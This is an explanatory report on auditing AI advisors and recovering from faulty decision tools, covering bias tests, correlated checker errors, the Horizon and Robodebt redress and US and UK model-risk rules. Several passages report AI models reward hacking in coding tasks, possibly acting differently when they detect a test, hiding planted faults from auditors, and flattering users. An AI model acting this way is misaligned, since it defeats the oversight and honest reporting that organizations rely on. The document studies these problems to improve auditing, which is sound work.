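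The result also depends on the material the auditor is given. *Audit tools of the trade* (Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues, 2026) used Petri to score AI models for reward hacking in programming tasks, on a scale from 1 to 10. In one pairing of auditor and model, the average score rose from 1.7 to 6.1 when the auditor also received records of the model's behaviour on a related test. Most of the increase appeared even when the auditor received only a summary of what that test was about. In another pairing, giving the auditor some real software to draw on lowered the score from 4.8 to 1.3.

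For two other kinds of bad behaviour, the extra material made no consistent difference. Still, a buyer might think a model with a score of 1.7 was safe if they did not know that a slightly different audit would have given 6.1. Scores for two advisors are comparable only if the auditors had the same material, and a low score is weak evidence of what a better-prepared auditor would have found.

### Changing one detail at a time

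An organization can test an advisor without access to its workings by giving it the same case many times with one detail changed and comparing the recommendations. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) applies this method to decisions about how urgently patients need care. A model rates a written case, then rates it again with one phrase added, such as a mention of the patient's social circumstances. The model is instructed to consider only clinical severity, so the rating should stay the same.

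A changed rating does not by itself prove bias, because AI models also react to meaningless changes. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) put 919 medical questions to the model DeepSeek-R1. Switching the patient's gender changed 14.9% of the answers, while merely rewording a sentence changed 14.1%. Someone who tested only the gender switch could easily have reported a gender bias.

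Yang and colleagues therefore recommend also measuring the effect of a harmless change, such as rewording. When they re-examined an earlier study of AI medical advice this way, only 5 of 120 tests showed an effect larger than that of rewording. With the same comparison, they still found a clear gender bias in a task where models infer people's occupations from short biographies.

Suppose a company asks its AI advisor whether to accept each of 400 bids from a supplier called Alder. It then asks again with the name changed to Birch, and a third time with the name Alder but slightly different wording.

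| Change to the bid | Answers that changed | From reject to accept | From accept to reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder becomes Birch | 60 of 400 | 45 | 15 |
| Different wording | 58 of 400 | 30 | 28 |

Changing the name mostly shifts answers in Birch's favour, while rewording shifts them both ways. Counting the changed answers would miss this difference, because the totals are almost the same. If the name had no effect, the 60 answers that changed with the name should split about evenly, and the chance of 45 or more favouring Birch would be about 1 in 15,000. The advisor recommends 30 more bids, or 7.5% of the total, when they come from Birch.

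The company can find this slant without knowing which bids were good. That makes the method especially useful for decisions whose outcomes become known late or never, such as refused loans. But it can't detect an error that affects both versions equally. If the advisor undervalued all foreign suppliers and Alder and Birch were both foreign, swapping their names wouldn't reveal the error.

The company also has to think of changing the supplier's name. It could try changing 100 different details, but with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm for each, about five would look suspicious by chance. If it investigated only results that would occur by chance less than 1 time in 2,000, the risk of any false alarm among the 100 would be about 5%, and the result for Birch would still meet the threshold.

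### Two vendors' advice under pressure

The same technique can show whether advisors from different vendors tend to favor different options. For *Behavioural feasible set*, Park (2026) wrote 20 business dilemmas, each with two defensible options. In one, a food company finds contamination that is below the legal limit but rising. It can halt production and look for the source, or keep producing and monitor the levels. Park put each dilemma to small models from OpenAI and Anthropic 50 times with neutral wording, and 50 times with each of three added pressures: shareholder returns, a financial crisis and competition.

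With neutral wording, both models chose the more cautious or ethical option in all 20 dilemmas. When Park added pressure, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini switched to favouring the commercial option in 15 of the 60 combinations of dilemma and pressure, while Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in one. The difference was largest where the decision affected people outside the company. GPT switched in seven of those nine cases and Claude in one. Neither model switched in dilemmas about physical safety or honesty.

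A company in a crisis could therefore get different advice depending on which vendor it had chosen months before. But the experiment doesn't show which advice is slanted. A model that still recommends halting production when money is short may be inflexible, or it may be right. Park sees the inflexibility as a limit that vendors impose through training, and argues that customers cannot remove it with better prompts. Three short additions to a prompt are weak evidence for such a strong claim, although it may well be true of some decisions.

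Park also compared two versions of Meta's model Llama, before and after the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. When asked to rank five groups by priority in business decisions, the raw version put shareholders first 69% of the time and customers first 8% of the time. The assistant put shareholders first 28% of the time and customers first 42%. Neither version weighted the groups evenly, so an organization can't count on finding a neutral model to compare its advisor with. It would have to write down its own priorities and measure how far the advice departs from them.

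### A second tool as a check

Asking a second AI system to check the first is cheap, but the two may share blind spots. Suppose each of two checkers misses 20% of faults. If their misses are independent, both will miss a given fault 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. If they share all their blind spots, both will miss it 20% of the time, and the second checker adds nothing. In general, if each checker misses a share m of faults and the correlation between their misses is r, then:

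share that both miss = m² + r × m × (1 − m)

With m = 0.2 and r = 0.5, the two checkers together miss 12%, three times as many as independence would suggest.

The classic evidence on this comes from ordinary software. Engineers had hoped to make critical systems safer by having separate teams write versions of the same program and combining their outputs by vote. Knight and Leveson tested this idea in 1986 in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, using 27 programs written by students at two universities. Each program used radar data to determine whether to launch a missile interceptor and had to pass 200 tests before entering the experiment.

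Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million further tests. Six never failed, and the others were each right more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the tests, about ten times the 127 or so expected if the programs had failed independently, and on two tests eight programs failed.

The programmers had made the same mistakes independently. Four of them compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results when a computer rounds the numbers. Others overlooked one of the two ways three points can form a straight line. Supporters of the voting method criticized the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of describing it inaccurately.

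Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. In another million tests, at least two of the 48 programs failed together 429 times, compared with 115 expected. Majority voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three, and 68% of all possible groups of three never failed.

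*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller gain across 12 AI models and 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised the share of fully correct results from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the improvement possible if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from the same model, voting achieved less than 30% of the possible improvement. Using different models helped much more than using different programming languages or prompts.

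AI models also make the same mistakes as each other on questions unrelated to programming. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had built them, so second opinions may not become more independent as AI improves. When one model's answers were used to mark another's, the marker accepted their shared mistakes as correct and so tended to overrate models weaker than itself.

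Different AI models also make similar errors when forecasting. On 568 questions, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The correlation between human forecasters' errors is typically 0.1 to 0.3. If two AI checkers each missed 20% of faults, and their misses had a correlation of about 0.77, as in these forecasts, both would miss the same 16% of faults. Two people who each missed 20%, with a correlation of 0.2, would both miss the same 7% or so.

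All of these studies measured ordinary mistakes, and hidden aims might be less widely shared between models. If a vendor's training led its model to favour one supplier, a competitor's model would have no particular reason to favour the same one. A second vendor's model could therefore be a better check on this kind of bias than on factual errors, unless the bias came from training data that both vendors had used. In either case, disagreement between two models is worth investigating, and agreement is only mildly reassuring.

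### How AI advisors differ from older tools

Unlike a spreadsheet, an AI advisor may pick up signs that it is being tested and behave differently, much as Volkswagen's software did during the official emissions test. Slater and colleagues call this a growing concern as models become more capable. A model that picks up these signs may not change its behaviour, but the possibility makes good results in an obvious test harder to trust. Results on an organization's own past cases, presented in their usual form, are probably better evidence.

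A risk model gives the same figure each time someone enters the same data, so one hand calculation can expose a wrong formula. An AI advisor may answer the same question differently each time, so one bad answer could be a fluke. Auditors therefore have to compare rates, such as the share of bids the advisor accepts under each name. The vendor may change those rates by updating the model, so Park recommends repeating the tests after every update, which would amount to a parallel run of the old and new versions.

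The most important difference for the people who receive the advice may be that an AI system can also generate arguments for it. At JPMorgan, staff had to write emails defending the Value-at-Risk figure that traders wanted. An AI system's recommendations come with a plausible justification, as Park points out. That justification may be just as fluent when the system is wrong, and a busy manager may find it easier to accept than to argue against.

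People can also question an AI advisor, unlike a spreadsheet. Asking it directly about its aims is unlikely to be enough, because the AuditBench models rarely revealed their planted faults. Asking it about cases is more useful, because an auditor can send as many as they want. A bank can check its risk model against only one new result a day, but Park collected 4,000 answers from each model, and the company in the example about Alder and Birch would need only 1,200. The main limit with an AI advisor is knowing which questions to ask, and the staff who handle the decisions every day are often better placed to know that than a professional auditor.

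## Repair, redress and the rules that followed

An organization that discovers a systematic error in a tool has to change how it makes future decisions and deal with past ones. The change can be quick. JPMorgan returned to its old VaR model within days of setting up its task force, and OpenAI restored the earlier GPT-4o within a week of releasing the flattering version. Dealing with past decisions takes much longer. In 2026, subpostmasters were still waiting for compensation, more than six years after the High Court ruled that Horizon had caused false shortfalls.

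### The steps of recovery

A full recovery has six steps:

1. Stop using the tool, or limit it to decisions that are easy to reverse.
2. Fall back on another method.
3. Find every decision that the tool affected.
4. Correct those decisions and compensate the people they harmed.
5. Establish what caused the fault.
6. Validate the repaired tool before anyone relies on it again.

An organization can stop using a faulty tool before it knows what caused the fault. JPMorgan was right to stop using its VaR model before it knew about the formula error, because waiting for an explanation would have prolonged the harm. But an organization often needs to know the cause before it can tell which decisions to correct. AXA Rosenberg could identify the affected portfolios only after it understood what its coding error did.

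Finding the affected decisions also depends on what records the organization has kept. Suppose a lender learns that its scoring model undervalued income from part-time work. If it has kept every application, it can run the corrected model on them and write to the people it wrongly refused. If it deletes refused applications after a year, it can identify only the people it wrongly refused within the past year.

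The last step is easy to skip because the people repairing a tool already believe they have found the problem. In April 2012, JPMorgan's staff corrected a fault in the market data behind their VaR model but left the much larger formula error in place.

### Repaying investors, welfare recipients and subpostmasters

Compensation was simplest to calculate at AXA Rosenberg. An investment firm knows what each client's portfolio held and how share prices moved, so it can estimate what a correctly built portfolio would have earned. If a $100 million portfolio lost 30% and a correct one would have lost 28.5%, the firm owes that client $1.5 million. In February 2011, ten months after telling its clients about the error, AXA Rosenberg agreed with the SEC to repay the full $217 million and pay a $25 million penalty. Later that year, Barr Rosenberg agreed to a $2.5 million penalty and a lifetime ban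 from the securities industry.

The Australian government also had good records of the money it had taken. In May 2020, six months after conceding the Amato case, it announced that it would refund A$721 million to about 373,000 people. It worked from its own list of debts, so recipients did not have to prove that they had overpaid.

A class action settlement in November 2020 added A$112 million to the refunds, to compensate people for the distress of a false debt and for months of living without the money. Split equally among the nearly 400,000 people affected, it would have come to less than A$300 each. The royal commission then published its evidence about what officials had known. With this much better evidence of wrongdoing, the claimants reopened the case, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million for the same harm. This was more than four times the first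 settlement.

The 555 subpostmasters who sued the Post Office over Horizon settled for £57.75 million in 2019, but most of it went on legal costs and on repaying the investors who had funded the case. The Post Office opened a scheme for other subpostmasters with shortfalls in May 2020 and first closed it to applications that November, according to *Post Office Horizon redress legal costs data as of 30 June 2026* (2026).

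This scheme relied on subpostmasters to come forward. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Post Office Horizon financial redress data as of 31 July 2026* (2026) lists 2,417 eligible claims by March 2021 and another 12,192 since then. If the Post Office had kept to its original deadline, it would have missed about five claimants in six.

| Case | Who identified the people affected | Payments | Time since the admission or ruling |
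|---|---|---|---|
| AXA Rosenberg | The firm, from its own records | $217 million | 10 months to the settlement |
| Robodebt | The government, from its list of debts | A$721 million in refunds, then A$112 million and A$475 million in compensation | 6 months to the announcement of refunds, almost 6 years to the last settlement |
| Horizon | Mostly the subpostmasters themselves | £1,666 million by July 2026 | More than 6½ years, with payments continuing |

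### Why Horizon took longest

Subpostmasters often had to reconstruct shortfalls from 10 or 20 years earlier, and many had covered them with their own money. In July 2026 the Post Office was still assessing the evidence of shortfalls for some late claims. Much of the harm was also non-financial or only indirectly financial. Some subpostmasters went to prison, lost their businesses and homes, or saw their families break up. These losses aren't recorded in any accounts, so each claim can require medical reports, accountants and lawyers.

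John Hyde, who has written a book about the scandal, puts more of the blame on the Post Office. In *Inside the Post Office compensation scandal*, Hyde (2026) attributes the slow, adversarial claims process largely to the organization's own approach.

The payment figures support Hyde to some extent. By the end of November 2024, almost five years after the judgment, the schemes had paid about £499 million to some 3,300 people. Over the next 20 months they paid more than twice that amount. The old records had not improved, but many claimants could now take a fixed sum of £75,000 instead of proving their losses in detail. More than 9,300 people in the shortfall scheme have taken a fixed sum, for a total of about £704 million.

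Fixed sums overpay some people, but people with small claims get their money sooner, and assessors can concentrate on claimants who think they lost more and ask for a full assessment. The Post Office has also paid about £120 million to top up earlier settlements, so individual assessment had often awarded less than the fixed sum and had taken longer.

Overturning convictions involved the same choice between examining each case accurately and acting quickly. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 in a single judgment in April 2021, including Seema Misra's, but by early 2024 the courts had overturned only about 100. Each appeal required someone to come forward and lawyers to examine an old case. In May 2024 Parliament passed a law that quashed hundreds of convictions at once in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, and Scotland passed its own. The government accepted that this might clear a few people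 who had stolen money. To receive compensation, claimants had to sign a statement that they were innocent.

By July 2026, 505 people had settled claims under the scheme for convictions. The original 555 claimants had done most to expose the fault, but 63 of them still had no final settlement. In October, Lloyd (2026) reported in *Post Office scandal* that 87% of claims had been settled, for more than £1.7 billion, and that wrongly prosecuted subpostmasters had until the following summer to apply.

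The search for affected cases also keeps widening. The government has announced an investigation into software that branches used before Horizon. Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026) discusses roughly 100 subpostmasters whom the Department for Work and Pensions prosecuted for benefit fraud, with the Post Office's support. The 2024 law does not cover those convictions.

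### Working without the tool

An organization can stop using a tool only if its staff have another way to do the work. JPMorgan, for example, still had its old model. But if a lender's staff assess 200 applications a day with an AI advisor and only 50 without it, withdrawing the advisor would create a backlog of 1,500 after ten working days. Under that pressure, managers may keep a tool they know is faulty.

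Staff may also have lost some of the skill they need. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues published a study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* of four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 to highlight suspicious areas on the screen. Doctors then did some examinations with the AI and some without.

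| Period | Examinations | Patients with an adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Three months before AI, without AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| Three months after AI arrived, without AI | 648 | 22.4% |
| Three months after AI arrived, with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

When the doctors worked without AI, the share of patients in whom they found adenomas was 6 percentage points lower than before (uncertainty range 1.6 to 10.5 points), or about 60 fewer patients per 1,000 examinations. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for differences such as patients' age and sex.

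The study was observational, so something other than AI may have caused the fall. Venet Osmani, a researcher at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that the number of examinations had risen from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully. Loss of skill is also a less certain explanation because these doctors found fewer adenomas with AI than they had without it a few months earlier, whereas randomized trials have generally found that AI raises detection. A heavier workload or a change in the mix of patients could explain both falls.

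Three months is also a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may instead have become less attentive because they were used to prompts, which would be easier to reverse. To find out, researchers could randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for a year and then test all of them without it. Until someone does this, the study justifies checking for loss of skill but is weak evidence of how large the loss is.

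Organizations can guard against the problem by having staff handle some cases without the tool. This keeps staff in practice and provides independent decisions to compare with the tool's.

Switching to another vendor is a less reliable fallback than it looks, because both vendors' products may run on the same model. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, study financial firms whose AI agents share one underlying model. In their mathematical analysis, adding more agents does not dilute a fault in that model. Their numbers are only illustrative, but the practical point is sound. A bank should check for a shared model before counting a second product as a fallback.

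### Rules before 2026

The American guidance on model risk, SR 11-7, was nine months old when JPMorgan adopted its faulty VaR model in January 2012. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that regulators had asked banks to review or validate every model at least once a year and to have their boards, or the boards' delegates, approve the policy on models annually. The regulators also suggested tying validators' pay to the quality of their reviews. They listed "measuring compliance with internal limits" among the uses of models, and JPMorgan used VaR for this purpose.

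JPMorgan had much of the structure that the guidance called for, including a separate review group, but that group approved the model before the office had fixed its known problems. Requiring a review could not ensure that the reviewers would insist on the repairs.

Britain's rules for government models followed a failure in 2012. The Department for Transport had chosen FirstGroup to replace Virgin as the train operator on the West Coast main line. Bidders had to promise a loan in case revenue fell short, and riskier bids required larger loans. To calculate the loans, officials used a model built for another purpose. It gave amounts in constant prices, but officials treated them as if they included inflation.

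With inflation at 2.5% a year, a loan of £200 million in constant prices comes to £256 million in cash after ten years. Confusing constant prices with cash made the loans too small, which favoured the bidder that carried more risk. The department had not given bidders the model, so they could not check the calculation. Virgin went to court, and officials found the errors while preparing their defence. The government cancelled the award in October 2012. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee later put the likely cost to taxpayers at £50 million or more.

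Nicholas Macpherson, the Treasury's most senior official, then reviewed the quality of models across government. His review, published in 2013, recommended that every model behind an important decision have a named senior owner. It led to the first edition of the Aqua Book, published in 2015. The book advised departments to match the amount of checking to the risk and to separate the roles of commissioning an analysis, doing it and assuring its quality. The 2025 edition, which replaced it, warns analysts about black-box AI.

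The Bank of England published its principles for how banks manage models in May 2023, and they took effect a year later. They apply to banks that have permission to use their own models to calculate capital requirements. The five principles cover identifying models and ranking them by risk; governance; development and use; independent validation; and measures to limit the harm when a model performs poorly. Each bank must make a senior manager responsible for the whole framework. The principles also apply to AI models. The Bank expects banks to consider similar controls for important calculations that do not count as models.

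### What the American guidance of April 2026 changed

In April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2. They kept *effective challenge*, which means critical analysis by people with the expertise to understand a model, the independence to be objective, and the standing in the organization to get it changed. Banks should still compare a model's results with actual outcomes and consider adjusting or rebuilding a model whose errors persist.

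SR 26-2 drops most of the specific demands in SR 11-7. Banks no longer have to validate models on a fixed schedule, and a general call for clear responsibilities replaces the detailed list of board duties. SR 11-7 also called for contingency plans in case a vendor's model became unavailable. SR 26-2 does not explicitly require them, as Sullivan & Cromwell point out, although banks that depend heavily on one vendor need them most.

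A bank with an urgent business need may use a model before validation is complete. The Federal Reserve advises the bank to explain the model's limitations to the people concerned and to consider restricting its use or monitoring it more closely. This is reasonable, but JPMorgan's experience shows the danger of making an exception for urgent needs, because the office that wanted its model approved quickly also regarded its need as urgent.

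The guidance is not enforceable. Regulators will not criticize a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act if poor control of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. SR 11-7 was not formally binding either, but its references to "supervisory expectations" left banks unsure what would happen if they ignored it. The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026) notes that the US Government Accountability Office had concluded that SR 11-7 was a rule for the purposes of congressional review.

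According to the FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026), the new guidance is most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Its definition of a model is also narrower. If a large bank used tools like those in the cases above, the guidance would cover only some of them:

| Tool | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan's VaR model | Yes | It applied statistical theory, even though it ran on spreadsheets |
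| Silicon Valley Bank's interest-rate model | Yes | It estimated values from financial theory |
| Robodebt's averaging | No | Simple arithmetic |
| Horizon's accounts | No | Rule-based software |
| An AI advisor built on a language model | No | Generative AI |

The regulators cite 15 years of supervisory experience, comments from the industry and advances in modelling. They want banks to concentrate on the models that matter most. A bank that has to validate every minor calculation will have less time for its main risk models, and complex models have more assumptions that can be wrong. But Horizon and Robodebt did enormous harm using simple bookkeeping and division. The regulators partly allow for such cases by asking banks to choose suitable controls for tools the guidance leaves out.

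### The exclusion of generative and agentic AI

The regulators excluded generative and agentic AI because these systems are "novel and rapidly evolving". SR 11-7 was written for conventional models, and a detailed rule for AI could be out of date within months. The American Banker article accepts that the old framework did not fit but objects that the regulators removed it without a replacement. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, argues that banks still have to face the risks, and Sullivan & Cromwell likewise conclude that general expectations about managing risk still apply.

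Novelty is a good reason to avoid detailed rules, but a weaker one for setting aside the general principles. A bank can compare an AI advisor's recommendations with outcomes, and give someone the authority to reject it, without knowing how the next model will work. A better argument for treating AI separately is that a validated system may not stay the same. Aldridge and Krawciw (2026), in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, note that traditional validation assumes stable behaviour between reviews, while some AI systems keep retraining and vendors can change a product's underlying model. They found that only 24 of 75 large American money managers that disclosed using AI reported a formal policy for governing it. They also report that 88% of finance professionals have no working framework for agentic AI, but that figure comes from a LinkedIn poll of self-selected participants.

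In April the regulators promised to ask "in the near future" for public comment on banks' use of AI, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). On 9 July the consulting firm CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described the request as planned, and there is no sign that the regulators had issued it by early December.

By June, bank examiners had already begun to ask about AI during routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). In September, an association of state regulators, whose members supervise about 79% of American banks, published questions and risk categories for examining AI, according to Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026).

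The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its own examiners, followed on 4 November. Its title is a recent executive order's term for AI in general. Several of its 16 components bear directly on recovery. For example, a bank may plan and test how it would detect a failure, suspend the system, continue its work by other means and put things right for customers. Examiners may also look at whether a bank monitors not only average performance but also rare events that could cause serious harm, which matters for an advisor that slants only a few answers.

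But the framework creates no requirements or expectations for banks, the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). Most of the framework's advice is about what a bank "may" or "could" do.

The OCC (2026) suggests ranking AI systems by the consequences of failure, how much authority a bank gives them to act and how closely people oversee them, rather than by sophistication. By that standard, simple software that can make payments may need more control than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. This is better than excluding simple tools, but it could lead banks to underrate the risk from AI advisors, because an advisor has no formal power to act and a person approves every decision. In the experiments on book buyers and hiring, people made the final decision but still tended to choose what a biased system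 favoured.

Critics also doubt that examiners can do much with what they find. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticize banks. The request mainly concerned risks that AI makes worse, but the same limits would apply to an examiner who found that nobody had tested a bank's AI advisor.

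### Whether validation rules reduce faults

No published study appears to have measured whether rules like SR 11-7 reduce the number of faulty models or the harm they do. JPMorgan and Silicon Valley Bank both had serious failures while the guidance was in force, so it was not sufficient. It may still have prevented others, since the faults that validators catch in time rarely become public.

Some evidence suggests that validation can help. For example, people who inspect spreadsheets find more than half of planted errors, and no independent reviewer had checked the code behind AXA Rosenberg's losses. These findings concern the checks themselves, but a rule reduces faults only if it makes organizations do checks they would otherwise have skipped, and do them well. In Britain, the National Audit Office found in 2022 that government departments were still applying the guidance on models unevenly,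 almost a decade after the Macpherson review.

Counting reported faults before and after a rule would not show whether the rule worked, because better review can raise the count even when there are fewer faults. Suppose a bank has 100 faulty models and its reviewers find 20. Under a new rule, developers take more care and produce only 80 faulty models, and better reviewers find 48 of them. The number of known faults more than doubles, while the number still undetected falls from 80 to 32.

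Researchers could run a better test by comparing American banks under different regulators between 2011 and 2017, because the FDIC adopted SR 11-7 six years after the other two regulators did. They could use outcomes that do not depend on validation, such as corrections to published accounts or the number of VaR exceptions. The comparison would be rough because many of the FDIC's banks are small and use few models. Researchers could also compare banks just above and just below the $30 billion threshold in the 2026 guidance, but regulators would have to start collecting the data now.
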